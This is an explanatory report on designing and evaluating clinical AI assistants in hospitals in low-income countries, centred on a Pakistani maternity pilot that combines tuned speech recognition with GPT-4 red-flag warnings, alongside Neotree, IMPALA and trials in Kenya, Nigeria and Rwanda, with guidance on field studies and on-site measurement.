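# Deploying an AI Assistant in a Hospital in a Low-Income Country: Study Design, Evaluation and Lessons from Pilots

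## Hospital AI assistants and what a low-income setting means

A clinical AI assistant is software that takes in what a health worker says or types about a patient and responds during the same visit with output such as a written record, a question about a missing detail, a warning or a suggested treatment. Most recent assistants use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that reads and writes free-form language, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The older term clinical decision support covers any software that gives a health worker advice or warnings about a particular patient, with or without AI. Developers expect these tools to help most where doctors are scarce, but those places often also lack the computers, electricity and network connections the software needs.

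### From the patient's words to a warning

*System X* (Mustafa, Ammara and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartphone assistant that ran for seven months, from October 2023 to April 2024, in the gynaecology outpatient department of a not-for-profit hospital in Pakistan.

Suppose a woman in her seventh month of pregnancy tells the doctor in Urdu that she has headaches and tires easily. A nurse has already entered her age, weight, pulse and blood pressure, which is 150/95. The doctor opens her record by its number, taps a microphone icon and dictates the history in a mixture of Urdu and English, adding a haemoglobin of 10.2 from a laboratory slip. Speech recognition software, a version of OpenAI's Whisper that the team adapted with recordings from eight local patients, transcribes the dictation. The LLM, GPT-4, receives the transcript and a dictionary of local medical terms. The screen then shows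 questions about unclear words, and the doctor types the answers. GPT-4 next sorts the material into the fields of an electronic medical record (EMR), the computer system that holds a facility's patient notes, tests and prescriptions. The EMR template calculates the weeks of pregnancy and the due date. The doctor corrects any errors and saves the record.

The warnings come last. Drawing on advice from a senior gynaecologist and British obstetric guidelines, the team had written thresholds into GPT-4's instructions: blood pressure above 140/90, haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, a body mass index above 30, and set levels of sugar in the blood and of sugar or protein in the urine. The invented patient crosses two of these thresholds, so her blood pressure and haemoglobin appear in red, as "red flags". Her missing urine test appears in yellow. High blood pressure in pregnancy can lead to eclampsia,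 a convulsion that staff can usually prevent by treating the woman early, and low haemoglobin means anaemia. The doctor decides what to do about either.

Each step works on the output of the step before it. If the speech recognition turns a haemoglobin of 10.2 into 12, the record looks complete and no warning appears. For that reason, the assistant asks clarifying questions and the doctor edits the record before it is saved. Evaluators also need to score the transcript, the record and the warning separately.

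Older decision-support systems follow fixed rules and don't use an LLM. The main hospital example is Neotree, a tablet system for newborn units in Malawi and Zimbabwe. *Adapting a digital quality improvement system (Neotree) for newborn care* describes how staff enter a baby's details on admission while the system prompts them, for instance to check the oxygen level, and guides them through diagnosis and management using algorithms based on clinical evidence. The same entries always produce the same advice, and a clinician can read and dispute every rule.

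Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, attribute the limited effect of rule-based tools in poorer countries to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a weak fit with routine work. An LLM can work from a clinician's ordinary notes, which removes much of the data entry. But it may invent content, and its advice may suit local diseases and shortages badly because its training text comes largely from high-income health systems. The Pakistani assistant combines the two designs. People wrote the thresholds, but an LLM applies them, so it can miss a red flag or raise a false one even when the record holds the right number.

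### Who uses the tools

Much depends on who uses the assistant. In Kenya and many other countries, the person giving primary care is often a clinical officer, a non-physician clinician with a diploma (three years in Kenya) who diagnoses and prescribes independently, frequently with no senior colleague to ask. Community health workers care for people in and around their homes and refer them onwards. They are essential to care where resources are short, yet often have no formal clinical training, as Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a protocol for a study in Rwanda. India's Accredited Social Health Activists and Uganda's Village Health Teams are community health workers.

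A gynaecologist will probably notice a wrong blood group or an absurd due date in an AI assistant's output, but a worker without that training may not be able to. Mustafa and colleagues hope to eventually reach the unskilled attendants present at 31% of deliveries in Pakistan, but they piloted with doctors and nurses first because unskilled workers could not check the output. Results from doctors therefore do not carry over to community health workers, even when the software is identical.

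Language causes problems for every group. Health workers mix English terms into local speech. The *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), by the global health organisation PATH and its partners, gives "blood pressure low hai" as an example of a phrase that speech software and LLMs trained on standard text cannot reliably interpret.

### What counts as low-income

The World Bank classifies economies each July by gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. The current classes apply until the end of June 2027. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the limits as $1,175 or less for low-income, $1,176 to $4,635 for lower-middle-income, $4,636 to $14,375 for upper-middle-income, and anything above that for high-income. The Bank smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates and adjusts the limits yearly for inflation.

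Seven countries matter most for the evidence on clinical assistants. In the July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda are low-income, and Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe are lower-middle-income. All seven had the same classifications in the previous year's list.

Only 25 countries are now low-income. The much more common term "low- and middle-income country" (LMIC) covers every country below the high-income threshold, including China. A finding "from LMICs" may therefore come from a large Chinese teaching hospital, so someone running a district hospital in Malawi should check which country it came from before relying on it.

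The income class is also based on a national average, so it can change for reasons unrelated to hospitals. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026, and according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the deciding factor was a census that cut the country's estimated population by 11.7%. This raised income per head without adding staff or equipment to any hospital.

Authors often write "low-resource" instead of "low-income", meaning a facility short of staff, equipment or reliable power, whatever the country's income class. The two terms only partly overlap. The Kenyan clinics in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues already had a cloud-based EMR into which developers could build an assistant. Pakistan is in the same income class as Kenya, but the Pakistani department saw around 3,000 patients a month and had one computer for data entry. Mwale, Pell and colleagues (2025) report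 in *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* that two or three children sometimes share a bed in the unit for the critically ill at Zomba Central Hospital, a government referral hospital in low-income Malawi. A developer needs to know both the country's income class and the state of the facility, but the state of the facility usually affects the design more.

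### From prototype to routine use

Between a working prototype and everyday care lie six stages, and each has its own question to answer.

A field study, or formative study, comes before design. It has to establish, through observation and interviews, how staff actually do their work and where it goes wrong. The Pakistani team watched the outpatient department for a week and interviewed 12 health professionals. The IMPALA team, which developed a vital-signs monitor for critically ill children in Malawi, studied how staff at Zomba monitored patients before introducing any device.

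Designers then have to fit the tool to those conditions. Some doctors in Pakistan followed the order of the printed antenatal card and others followed their own clinical reasoning, so the team let them fill in the sections of the record in any order.

Testing before live use checks whether the software gives correct and safe answers on local material while no patient depends on them. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and compared the answers of five LLMs with those of local clinicians. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in Kenya with 507 written cases in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*.

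A live pilot tests whether ordinary staff and real patients use the tool, whether it copes with noise and interruptions, and whether its errors reach the patient. The Pakistan maternity pilot ran alongside the paper records, which limited the harm a bad entry could do. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that village health teams in four Ugandan districts have piloted an AI-assisted system for spotting outbreaks of feverish illness. That system is for community surveillance, so the pilot provides little evidence about bedside care in hospitals.

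A pilot cannot show whether care is better than it would have been anyway. That takes a comparison study, and two choices largely fix what such a study can prove. One is what to count. A process measure records what staff did or wrote, such as whether the notes contain a diagnosis, and a patient outcome records what happened to the patient, such as recovery or death. Notes can improve while patients fare no differently. The other choice is whom to compare with whom:

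- In Malawi, Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues (2022) carried out an observational study, *Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death*, on software that helps staff judge the condition of the unborn baby during labour. Nobody was assigned to an arm by chance.
- In Nigeria, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two outpatient clinics write a care plan and then gave them the option to revise it after feedback from an LLM. Both plans concern the same patient, whom a physician on site also saw.
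- In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups to an arm by chance. Each group was one clinical officer with all of that officer's patients, since a clinician could hardly forget between one patient and the next what the assistant had just suggested. The tool was AI Consult, the LLM assistant in the clinics of Penda Health. An earlier publication about it from the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), is a study of everyday use.

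The last question is whether the tool keeps working and stays worth its cost in routine use, after the project team has left. Neotree has progressed furthest towards routine use in hospitals. Staff use it for every newborn admitted to the neonatal units of Sally Mugabe Central Hospital and Chinhoyi Provincial Hospital in Zimbabwe and Kamuzu Central Hospital in Malawi, according to *Development and Implementation of Digital Diagnostic Algorithms for Neonatal Units*. Junior physicians run the Sally Mugabe unit under a consultant's supervision, while nurses or midwives lead the other two, so the same system has quite different users.

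Real projects seldom follow these stages in order. The Neotree team held workshops in Bangladesh in 2014 and built a prototype app in 2015, and only then interviewed staff at Zomba about barriers to good newborn care (*Protocol for an intervention development and pilot implementation evaluation study*). Afterwards, 46 Malawian health workers helped to develop a second version. Going back a stage did the project no obvious harm, but skipping ahead is riskier, and funding can encourage it. In January 2026, five months before the Kenyan trial appeared, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*).

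### Which evidence comes from where

The table places the main cases by country, facility and the furthest stage that their published studies describe.

| Case | Country and class | Setting | Kind of tool | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan maternity pilot | Pakistan, lower-middle | Hospital outpatient department | LLM with speech recognition | Live pilot |
| AI Consult | Kenya, lower-middle | 16 primary care facilities | LLM | Comparison study |
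| LLM feedback on care plans | Nigeria, lower-middle | Two outpatient clinics | LLM | Comparison study |
| Questions from community health workers | Rwanda, low | Community care | LLM | Testing before use |
| Fever surveillance | Uganda, low | Village health teams | AI-assisted surveillance | Live pilot |
| Fetal monitoring | Malawi, low | Community hospital in Lilongwe | AI-supported monitoring | Comparison study |
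| IMPALA | Malawi, low | Children's high-dependency unit | Vital-signs monitor | Live pilot |
| Neotree | Malawi, low; Zimbabwe, lower-middle | Three neonatal units | Rule-based decision support | Routine use |

Most evidence on LLM assistants in live use in poorer countries comes from outpatient care in lower-middle-income countries. The hospital evidence from low-income countries comes mostly from Malawi and covers monitoring and rule-based tools. None of it involves a live LLM assistant on the wards of a hospital in a low-income country, so anyone planning one has to draw on both groups of studies. The Malawian studies are useful for learning about alarms, power cuts and staff who rotate every week. Evidence on LLM errors and how clinicians respond to LLM advice has to come from outpatient care in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, where patients usually go home the same day and the next shift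 never has to act on the record.

The hospitals in these cases are not small. Area 25 Community Hospital in Lilongwe, for example, had 7,500 deliveries in a single year, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *AI used to reduce intrapartum stillbirths and early neonatal deaths in Malawi*.

Evidence on medical AI in general is also thin. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* found 475 studies up to July 2025, of which 305 came from China, 46 from lower-middle-income countries and five from low-income countries. Only 3% of the 475 reached clinical deployment. *Beyond the algorithm* cites an earlier review of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice from 2018 to 2023, of which four took place in low- or middle-income countries. Most of that work predates LLM assistants. *Artificial intelligence and the future of maternal and newborn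 health* aimed to cover low-income countries but had to include studies from richer ones because direct evidence was so limited. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, describes safety evidence from low-resource settings as scarce.

Four of the LLM publications also have co-authors in common. Menon, Emmanuel-Fabula, Denniston, Liu and Mateen are co-authors of the Kenyan trial, the Kenyan test on written cases, the Rwandan question set and the Rwandan protocol. This overlap makes the methods easier to compare across the two countries, but it also means the four publications are not independent checks on one another. The Nigerian and Pakistani work, by other teams, therefore deserves more weight than its size alone would justify.

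## Studying the hospital before building anything

A head of department asked how patients move through a clinic will usually describe the official procedure. What staff do when the waiting room is full may be quite different, and an assistant has to fit what they do. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) call the first "work-as-imagined" and the second "work-as-done". They studied the small team that decides when to send specialist critical-care crews to emergencies in Wales. They did this before anyone had designed any software, which left open the option of building nothing.

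A formative study consists of interviewing, watching, following patients and counting. The Pakistan maternity pilot team did the first three with two observers and about a week on site, which a small project could also manage, but it did much less counting.

### Whom to interview and where to stand

Mustafa and colleagues interviewed 12 people in the gynaecology department: two consultants, four postgraduate residents, four house officers (juniors on rotation) and two nurse navigators, who are nursing graduates training in gynaecology. Each grade handles a different part of the record, so interviews with consultants alone would have missed most of the process. A nurse takes the vital signs, the doctor on duty takes the history, and the consultant hears that doctor's summary and decides on a plan.

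Their 17 interview questions are mostly concrete. In what order do you complete the antenatal card? Which parts of it are unnecessary or hard to fill in? What happens to the records of a woman who misses a visit and then returns? Do the charts for fetal growth suit the local population? None of the 17 is about AI, which was sensible because people describe their own routine more reliably than they predict how they would use a product they have never seen.

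Interviews also go better right after the work they are about. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), two researchers joined six critical-care teams on their morning rounds, in four hospitals of a large academic system, and then interviewed clinicians for 10 to 20 minutes. When there was time, they also asked the clinicians to talk through a treatment decision for two written cases, which gives researchers the reasoning behind a choice that is hard to see by watching rounds.

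In Pakistan, two of the researchers spent about three hours a day for a week in the waiting area, the antenatal and examination rooms, the outpatient desks and the consultants' offices. They took notes separately and merged them afterwards so each could correct the other. Both were women, which probably made it easier to get access to a gynaecology department.

They also accompanied one consenting patient through her whole consultation, noting how staff took her history, and obtained a blank copy of the card. Following a patient shows the handovers between staff, which no single staff member sees from start to finish. But one patient is a very small sample, and a better one would include women on first and return visits, a woman referred from another facility and, most importantly, someone with an abnormal result.

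Care may be delayed even after somebody has noticed an abnormal result. An obstetrician writing for Think Global Health recalls a morning in 2016 at a nonprofit hospital in rural Cambodia. A woman who had just given birth had a large and growing pocket of blood in the vulva, and a colleague tried for more than two hours to stop the bleeding before calling for help. The patient narrowly survived. The obstetrician believes no triage software would have changed this, because the hospital had never defined when the midwife had to call someone senior. A field team can look for the same problem by taking a set of recent abnormal findings and asking who saw each one, whom they told and when somebody acted.

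### From field notes to seven requirements

Researchers make notes and transcripts usable by coding them, which means attaching a short label to each passage and then grouping the labels. Mustafa and colleagues used inductive coding, taking the labels from the material rather than from a list drawn up beforehand. Two of them coded the interviews and settled differences by discussion. The team grouped labels such as "follow-up frequency" and "patient education" into broader themes, including "inconsistencies in documentation" and "patient retention challenges".

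The labels used to sort observed exchanges need revising as the work goes on. In Wales, the observer first sorted exchanges by whether they took place by telephone, by radio, face to face or by computer. Within an hour, the observer saw that most exchanges were between the two people at the desk, and changed the labels to describe what those two told each other and whether the other had asked for it. The observer spent two more hours refining and checking the labels, then recorded 17 further hours with the finished scheme. The pair exchanged information about once every two minutes, so software that needed long stretches of attention would have suited them badly.

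In Pakistan, the coding showed a crowded department that kept almost no information about its patients. Staff typed only the diagnosis and the prescribed medicines into a computer. They wrote everything else, including the medical and family history, by hand on a paper antenatal card, which the patient took home. If she lost or forgot the card, staff did not have her history. From these observations, the team drew up seven design requirements, all based on three of the findings, and refined them during later testing.

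Four of the requirements came from problems with the card. It had little structure and no room for long follow-up, so the first requirement was a phone-based record that carries over from visit to visit and allows quick edits before saving. In the finished app, each woman has a unique medical number, and on a return visit the doctor updates only two of the six sections. Patients also had to bring their own test reports, and staff relied on patients' memory for vaccinations, so the second requirement was a way to upload images of laboratory and scan reports. The third was that doctors could complete the sections in any order, and the fourth was extra fields and follow-up questions for commonly missed symptoms.

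Doctors marked anything that might complicate the pregnancy on the card in red pencil, but each did so differently. To make this more consistent, the team required the app to raise red flags automatically and the doctor to acknowledge or edit them before finalising the record. The app prints the flags in red text to imitate the pencil, so staff did not have to learn a new sign.

The remaining two requirements come from things doctors worked out informally. Doctors calculated the weeks of pregnancy on separate phone apps and copied the answer onto the card, so the new record calculates it automatically. They also guessed a woman's economic circumstances from her appearance and manner of speaking, and nobody screened for domestic abuse, so the team required a section on social and economic history. Unlike the automatic calculation, this section adds work to a crowded clinic, and the team could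 not tell from a week of observation whether doctors would find the time.

None of the seven requirements covers the network, background noise or the length of a consultation. None of the 12 people interviewed looked after the hospital's equipment or connections, and poor connectivity was later a problem throughout the pilot. The published findings are also unclear about how many computers the hospital had. They refer to a single computer for data entry and, a few lines later, to desktop computers that only consultants could use and that nobody used for patient records. Walking through the rooms and counting the computers would have settled this.

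### Timing and counting

Timing tasks directly is more reliable than asking staff how long they take. In workshops, users of the Neotree tablets complained that admitting a baby with them took too long. One put it at 15 to 20 minutes, and another pointed out that there might be "6 babies screaming". *Development and Implementation of Digital Diagnostic Algorithms for Neonatal Units* cites a separate time-use analysis that found similar admission times with Neotree and with paper. Without that comparison, a team would have blamed the tablet. The complaint may still be fair, since 15 minutes is a long time on a short-staffed unit whatever the method.

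Two standard methods produce such baselines. In a time and motion study, an observer shadows one worker and writes down every task, where it happens and how long it takes. *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* did this in two-hour blocks, with observers who mostly had no clinical experience. In work sampling, which is cheaper, the observer goes round the unit at fixed intervals, every 15 minutes in *Studying nursing activities in inpatient units*, and notes what each nurse is doing at that moment. If 30 of 100 notes record a nurse writing, writing takes up roughly 30% of the nurses' time.

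The number of rounds needed depends on the acceptable margin of error, which for a share *p* estimated from *n* notes is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 0.3, 100 notes give a margin of nine percentage points, and reducing it to five takes about 320 notes. An observer who records four nurses every 15 minutes collects 128 notes in an eight-hour shift, so three shifts would be enough. In practice there should be more shifts, because a nurse who is writing at 10:00 is quite likely to be writing at 10:15.

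A third approach counts what staff leave undone. Gathara, Serem and colleagues (2019), in *Missed nursing care in newborn units*, observed the care of 216 babies in six Nairobi hospitals and recorded whether nurses did each task that national experts considered necessary for a baby that ill. The observer was a nutritionist, who would know the equipment and the ward's language but would be less inclined than a nurse to judge by personal habits. Nurses completed 60% of the expected tasks on average. They almost always handed over between shifts (97%), but reviewed only 38% of babies as the standards required and did 15% of the expected assessments of babies under phototherapy (light treatment for jaundice).

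The same study points to staffing as a likely reason. The median was three babies per nurse in private hospitals and 19 in public ones, with a maximum above 25. Babies on shifts with 12 or more per nurse scored 24 percentage points lower than those on shifts with three or fewer. Because the crowded units were mostly public, the effect of staffing cannot be fully separated from other differences between the hospitals. Still, these numbers should make a developer hesitate before building a tool that reminds nurses to check babies. A nurse caring for 19 babies probably already knows they need checking, and each reminder takes time away from their care.

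Counting can also show which step of the work an assistant should support. The Welsh team receives a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends a crew to about 15 incidents. Wilson and colleagues identified three decisions in this process. They concluded that AI support was most promising for the first, choosing which calls to open and read, rather than for the more obvious last one, deciding whether to send a crew.

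### Asking staff what they need to know

Several projects have used workshops to find out what advice people lack and what a correct answer would be, since observing how they work reveals little about either.

Neotree's second round of development is the most methodical example. Between August 2021 and April 2022, newborn specialists from Zimbabwe, Malawi and the United Kingdom held 11 online workshops, each on a particular diagnosis. For every condition, they decided how and when staff should measure it, how to categorise the measurements, how to write the rule in code and what treatment to advise, and they identified what still needed research. The Zimbabwean and Malawian members knew what equipment each unit had, so the group could keep the system from recommending treatment that a unit couldn't give. Where national guidelines differed, for example on the birth weight below which a baby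 goes to the neonatal unit, the group wrote a separate version for each country.

The designers have to know details as fine as which thermometers the ward owns. World Health Organization guidelines define mild hypothermia as 36.0 to 36.4°C, moderate as 32.0 to 35.9°C and severe as below 32°C. The workshop's rules classed a reading above 35.9°C and below 36.5°C as mild, and one above 31.9°C and below 36°C as moderate. These rules work for a thermometer with one decimal place, but a reading of 35.95°C would satisfy both.

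The experts had little trouble defining low birth weight, convulsions and low blood sugar. Sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and brain injury around birth were harder to define, and after several meetings the experts passed both to international working groups for further research. It is better for a project to discover in a meeting that a diagnosis is hard to define than after a live system has given confident advice about it. The team then wrote mock cases to check that each rule fired when it should, and tested them first among themselves and then with staff who used Neotree daily.

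In Kenya, PATH turned to the nurses who provide most primary care, often diagnosing and prescribing without a doctor, to build a set of realistic cases for testing LLMs. The method also suits designing an assistant. *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* (Wanjiru and Newton, 2025) gives as typical questions which laboratory test to order when working alone and when to refer a patient with overlapping symptoms. Nearly all the nurses had no previous experience of AI.

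PATH's *Designing Trust*, a handbook based on this work and similar projects in Nigeria and Rwanda, recommends drawing a journey map first. The nurse sets out a working day step by step and marks the difficulties at each step. The cases then come from those steps. Asking nurses "What do you need to know before you decide about this patient?" works better than asking them for questions in general, which tends to produce the questions they ask patients.

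According to the handbook, the team wanted 5,000 cases and planned for 125 nurses to write 40 each and 60 clinicians to answer 85 each. Some nurses could not produce 40, some who had accepted never came, and some of the cases were too poor to use. In the end, 145 nurses took part and 51 clinicians answered 5,107 cases. PATH advises inviting more people than the calculation requires and collecting more cases than the target.

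In a workshop, a nurse describing a case will leave out the queue behind the patient, the telephone and the tablet that needs charging. Neotree's online meetings were good for deciding what advice to give, and PATH's for finding out where nurses feel unsure. Neither could replace the week in the Pakistani clinic, where researchers learned about the red pencil and the phone calculators.

### What a short visit misses

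Observing for three hours a day for a week covers at most 21 of the week's 168 hours. That may be enough for an outpatient clinic, but wards also run at night, with fewer staff. Researchers often leave out nights for convenience or to keep their data uniform. *Visualization of Midwives' Professional Work Time*, from a Japanese university hospital, covers only weekday day shifts, by design.

The Nairobi study had a better design. From a three-week period in each hospital, Gathara and colleagues randomly selected 144 hours of 12-hour shifts: three weekday days, three weekday nights, three weekend days and three weekend nights. One observer can cover three neighbouring cots at a time. A project that cannot observe for this long could still watch one night and one weekend shift, and should choose them at random so that the ward manager doesn't offer the quiet ones. For ethical reasons, the study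 left out babies likely to die within 12 hours, so it is of little use for designing an alarm for the sickest babies.

Power cuts and equipment faults need to be measured with instruments, because staff stop noticing them. During Neotree's workshops, the three-year-old tablets crashed or ignored the user's touch. The clinicians showed no frustration and explained that they had adapted to the same faults on the ward. An interviewer who asked them about problems might not have heard about these faults. Staff might also not mention the few minutes without power before a generator takes over, which do no harm to a lamp but can interrupt a recording or shut down a router.

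People also work differently when they are watched (the Hawthorne effect), but how much is uncertain. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review of primary care in LMICs, reports one comparison of direct observation with standardised patients, trained actors whom staff take for real patients. Staff scored a median of 16.4 percentage points higher when an observer was present, with individual measures ranging from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher. In another study, scores based on patients' accounts of their care were 13 points higher after the researchers arrived at the clinic.

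In contrast, *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* compared the registers for children seen with and without an observer and found mostly small differences. Only one of the four larger differences was statistically significant. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have exaggerated the effect of observation by measuring observed and unobserved care in different ways. That is reasonable, but registers only show what health workers write down, and according to the review, these records may not be accurate.

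It is safer to treat observed performance as the best the department can do and to check it against records from weeks when no researcher was there. Gathara and colleagues also spent a week in each hospital before recording anything, so that nurses could get used to the observers. If staff are on their best behaviour during the baseline and have relaxed by the time of the pilot, the assistant will look less useful than it is, and it will look more useful than it is if the pilot is full of attentive researchers.

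### What to measure on site

The list below is for a team with one or two weeks in a single department. Most items need only a watch, a phone and permission to read the registers.

| Measure | How to take it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and staff on duty, by shift | Count from registers and rosters, including nights and weekends | How much time staff can spare per patient |
| Length of a visit, and minutes spent writing | Time visits with staff of every grade | The baseline for any later claim of time saved |
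| Handovers during a visit | Follow several patients from arrival to exit | Who enters data and who needs to see it |
| Gaps in the present record | Check a sample of cards for empty fields; count patients who arrive without one | Whether record-keeping is the real problem |
| Time from an abnormal reading to action | Trace recent cases backwards through notes and staff | Whether a warning would change anything |
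| Working devices in each room | Switch on every one and note who uses it | Whether to supply phones, tablets or nothing |
| Power cuts | Leave a logger plugged in day and night, for longer than the visit if possible | Battery size and what must work offline |
| Network | In each room, at the busiest hour, send a recording as long as a real dictation on every available network | Whether the software can depend on a remote server |
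| Noise | Record test speech where doctors sit, with the clinic full | Whether dictation is realistic |
| Local words and abbreviations | Copy them from notes and conversations | The vocabulary that speech software and LLM must handle |
| Tests and medicines in stock | Compare the shelves and laboratory with national guidelines | Which advice staff can follow |
| Staff rotation | Read the roster for the past few months | How often training has to start again |

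## Designing the assistant around speech, records, connections and staff time

After its field study, a team must decide how staff enter information, where the software runs, when its advice appears and how closely that advice follows local practice. These choices affect one another. For example, dictation saves typing, but a sound recording is a much larger file than a typed note, so sending it requires a better connection.

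### Speaking, typing or tapping

Mustafa and colleagues made speech the main way of entering information partly because only the consultants had computers, and a doctor can dictate into a phone without a desk. Staff could also speak Urdu, English or a mixture of the two, and the team hoped that birth attendants who cannot read or write would one day use the app. Earlier research they cite found that combining dictation with typing made documentation 26% faster but doubled the length of the notes. Longer notes are a drawback when the next doctor has only a few minutes to read them.

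The finished app still involves a lot of typing. The nurse types the vital signs. The doctor dictates six sections in a fixed order so that none is skipped: medical history, family history, social and economic history, previous pregnancies, the current pregnancy and the plan. After each section, the doctor types answers to the LLM's questions about doubtful words. Once the doctor has checked the record, more questions follow about matters it does not cover, such as the husband's blood group or inherited illness in a marriage between cousins. The doctor sees the red flags only after typing these answers too.

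When seven staff members tried the app, the extra questions took over three minutes on average, longer than dictating the medical history. The completion rate was only 50%. A birth attendant who cannot write could not use this version. The same team has since built a simpler tool, described by the Gates Foundation, that lets women answer health questions by voice over WhatsApp, in their own language, before they see the doctor. This uses waiting time instead of consultation time, though the doctor still has to add the examination findings.

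Speech also makes a consultation less private. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual health chatbot, young Pakistani women avoided voice input and typed a mix of English and Urdu in Latin letters. They were not clinicians and the subject was sensitive, so a doctor dictating a blood test may feel differently. But some staff in the Pakistan maternity pilot used the record's section on social and economic history to ask about domestic abuse. A doctor who dictates the answer in a crowded outpatient room, or in front of relatives, could put the patient at risk.

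Staff can use buttons in noisy places and without being overheard. *Lightweight Mobile Automated Assistant-to-physician for Global Lower-resource Areas* (2021) describes an app, tested in two Pakistani hospitals, that chose each question according to the previous answers and let staff respond by tapping. But with buttons, staff can enter only what the designers foresaw. Mustafa and colleagues had this problem even with dictation, because their first template discarded any detail that had no field of its own. They had to add a free field for additional information.

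A sensible compromise is for staff to dictate the narrative part of a note and type the numbers. Typing a haemoglobin of 10.2 takes four taps, and a wrong digit can do more harm than several misspelled words.

### Speech recognition tuned on 16 minutes of recordings

Developers measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the automatic transcript with a person's transcript of the same recording and count the words that are wrong (substitutions, *S*), missing (deletions, *D*) or added (insertions, *I*). The rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of words spoken. Suppose a doctor says "no history of high blood pressure" and the software drops the "no". One of six words is missing, so the rate is 17%. If the software keeps the "no" but misspells "pressure", the rate is also 17%, although the first error reverses the meaning and the second is harmless.

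Before any adaptation, Whisper had a word error rate of 45.7% on recordings of eight patients totalling about 16 minutes. Another model, MMS, had a rate of 60.9%. Both performed poorly when speakers switched between Urdu and English within a sentence.

The team then tuned Whisper by training it further on their own recordings. They cut the recordings into pieces of under 30 seconds, the longest Whisper accepts for training, and transcribed each piece twice, once in the Arabic-based script normally used for Urdu and once in Latin letters. Adjusting the whole model made it worse, probably because a large model can memorise so few examples. Low-rank adaptation worked better. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, here equal to 1% of the model's adjustable values. The error rate fell to 28.9% for the Arabic-based script and 16.4% for Latin letters, so the team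 chose the Latin version for the pilot.

This is a large improvement for very little work, but 16 minutes of recordings is a weak basis for it. At an ordinary speaking pace the recordings contain perhaps 2,000 words, so many drug names and complications can have appeared at most once. Eight consultations also cannot represent the voices and accents of the 26 staff who later used the app. Most importantly, Mustafa and colleagues do not mention keeping any recordings back for the test. If they tested the tuned model on the recordings it was trained on, the 16.4% partly measures how well it remembered those eight consultations.

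Urdu has no standard spelling in Latin letters, so a word meaning "do" can appear as "kertay", "krte", "krtay" or "krty". If the software and the human transcriber spell it differently, a correct word is counted as an error, which makes the total too high.

The tuned model was good enough to start a supervised pilot in which doctors checked every record, but its test results did not predict how the app would perform in live use, where the rate was at first twice as high. It would be safer to record staff of every grade at busy and quiet hours, and to keep some speakers out of the training data so that the model is tested on new voices. The team collected more recordings for tuning during the first phase of the pilot.

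### Turning the transcript into a record

GPT-4 receives a dictionary of 108 terms with each transcript. Many are ordinary obstetric words and abbreviations, but some translate local usage, such as "sugar" for diabetes, "dil ka marz" for heart disease, "nasha" for substance abuse and "pehla hamal" for a first pregnancy. The team compiled the list by comparing automatic transcripts with manual ones, and senior obstetricians at the hospital checked it. Before this, GPT-4 did not interpret "sugar" as diabetes and filled in the record wrongly. The team also wanted the dictionary to reduce clarification questions, which take up the doctor's time.

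A dictionary with one meaning per term can also mislead. This one defines "blood pressure" as hypertension and "height" as fundal height, the distance from the pubic bone to the top of the womb. But a doctor who says "blood pressure normal" means the measurement, and the nurse also records the woman's own height. GPT-4 has to work out the meaning from context, so a test of the system should include sentences where the everyday meaning is correct.

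How the software handles fields that nobody mentions matters even more. In early tests, it filled them with a vague "No information". The team therefore told doctors to say "no information" when a field did not apply, and instructed GPT-4 to write "No" for anything that nobody had mentioned. This keeps records tidy, but "No" beside hypertension can mean either that the patient has never had it or that the doctor forgot to ask. It also undermines the yellow notices, which are meant to point out gaps in the history. A separate entry, "not asked", would avoid the problem.

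GPT-4 also sometimes left fields out or put information in the wrong one. The team solved this with structured output, which forces the LLM's answer into a fixed list of named fields. This guarantees the form of the record, but the content of a field can still be wrong.

GPT-4 then compares the record with the thresholds for red flags. Besides the limits for blood pressure (140/90), haemoglobin (11 g/dL) and body mass index (30), these are:

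- a blood sugar of 160 mg/dL or more at any time of day, or an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) of 7% or more;
- a urine dipstick result of at least 1+ for albumin, a protein, or at least 2+ for sugar.

The first red flags were correct but long. For example, they explained what body mass index is, and doctors had neither the time nor the wish to read such explanations. The team then added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the LLM with the question. The collection included British obstetric guidelines.

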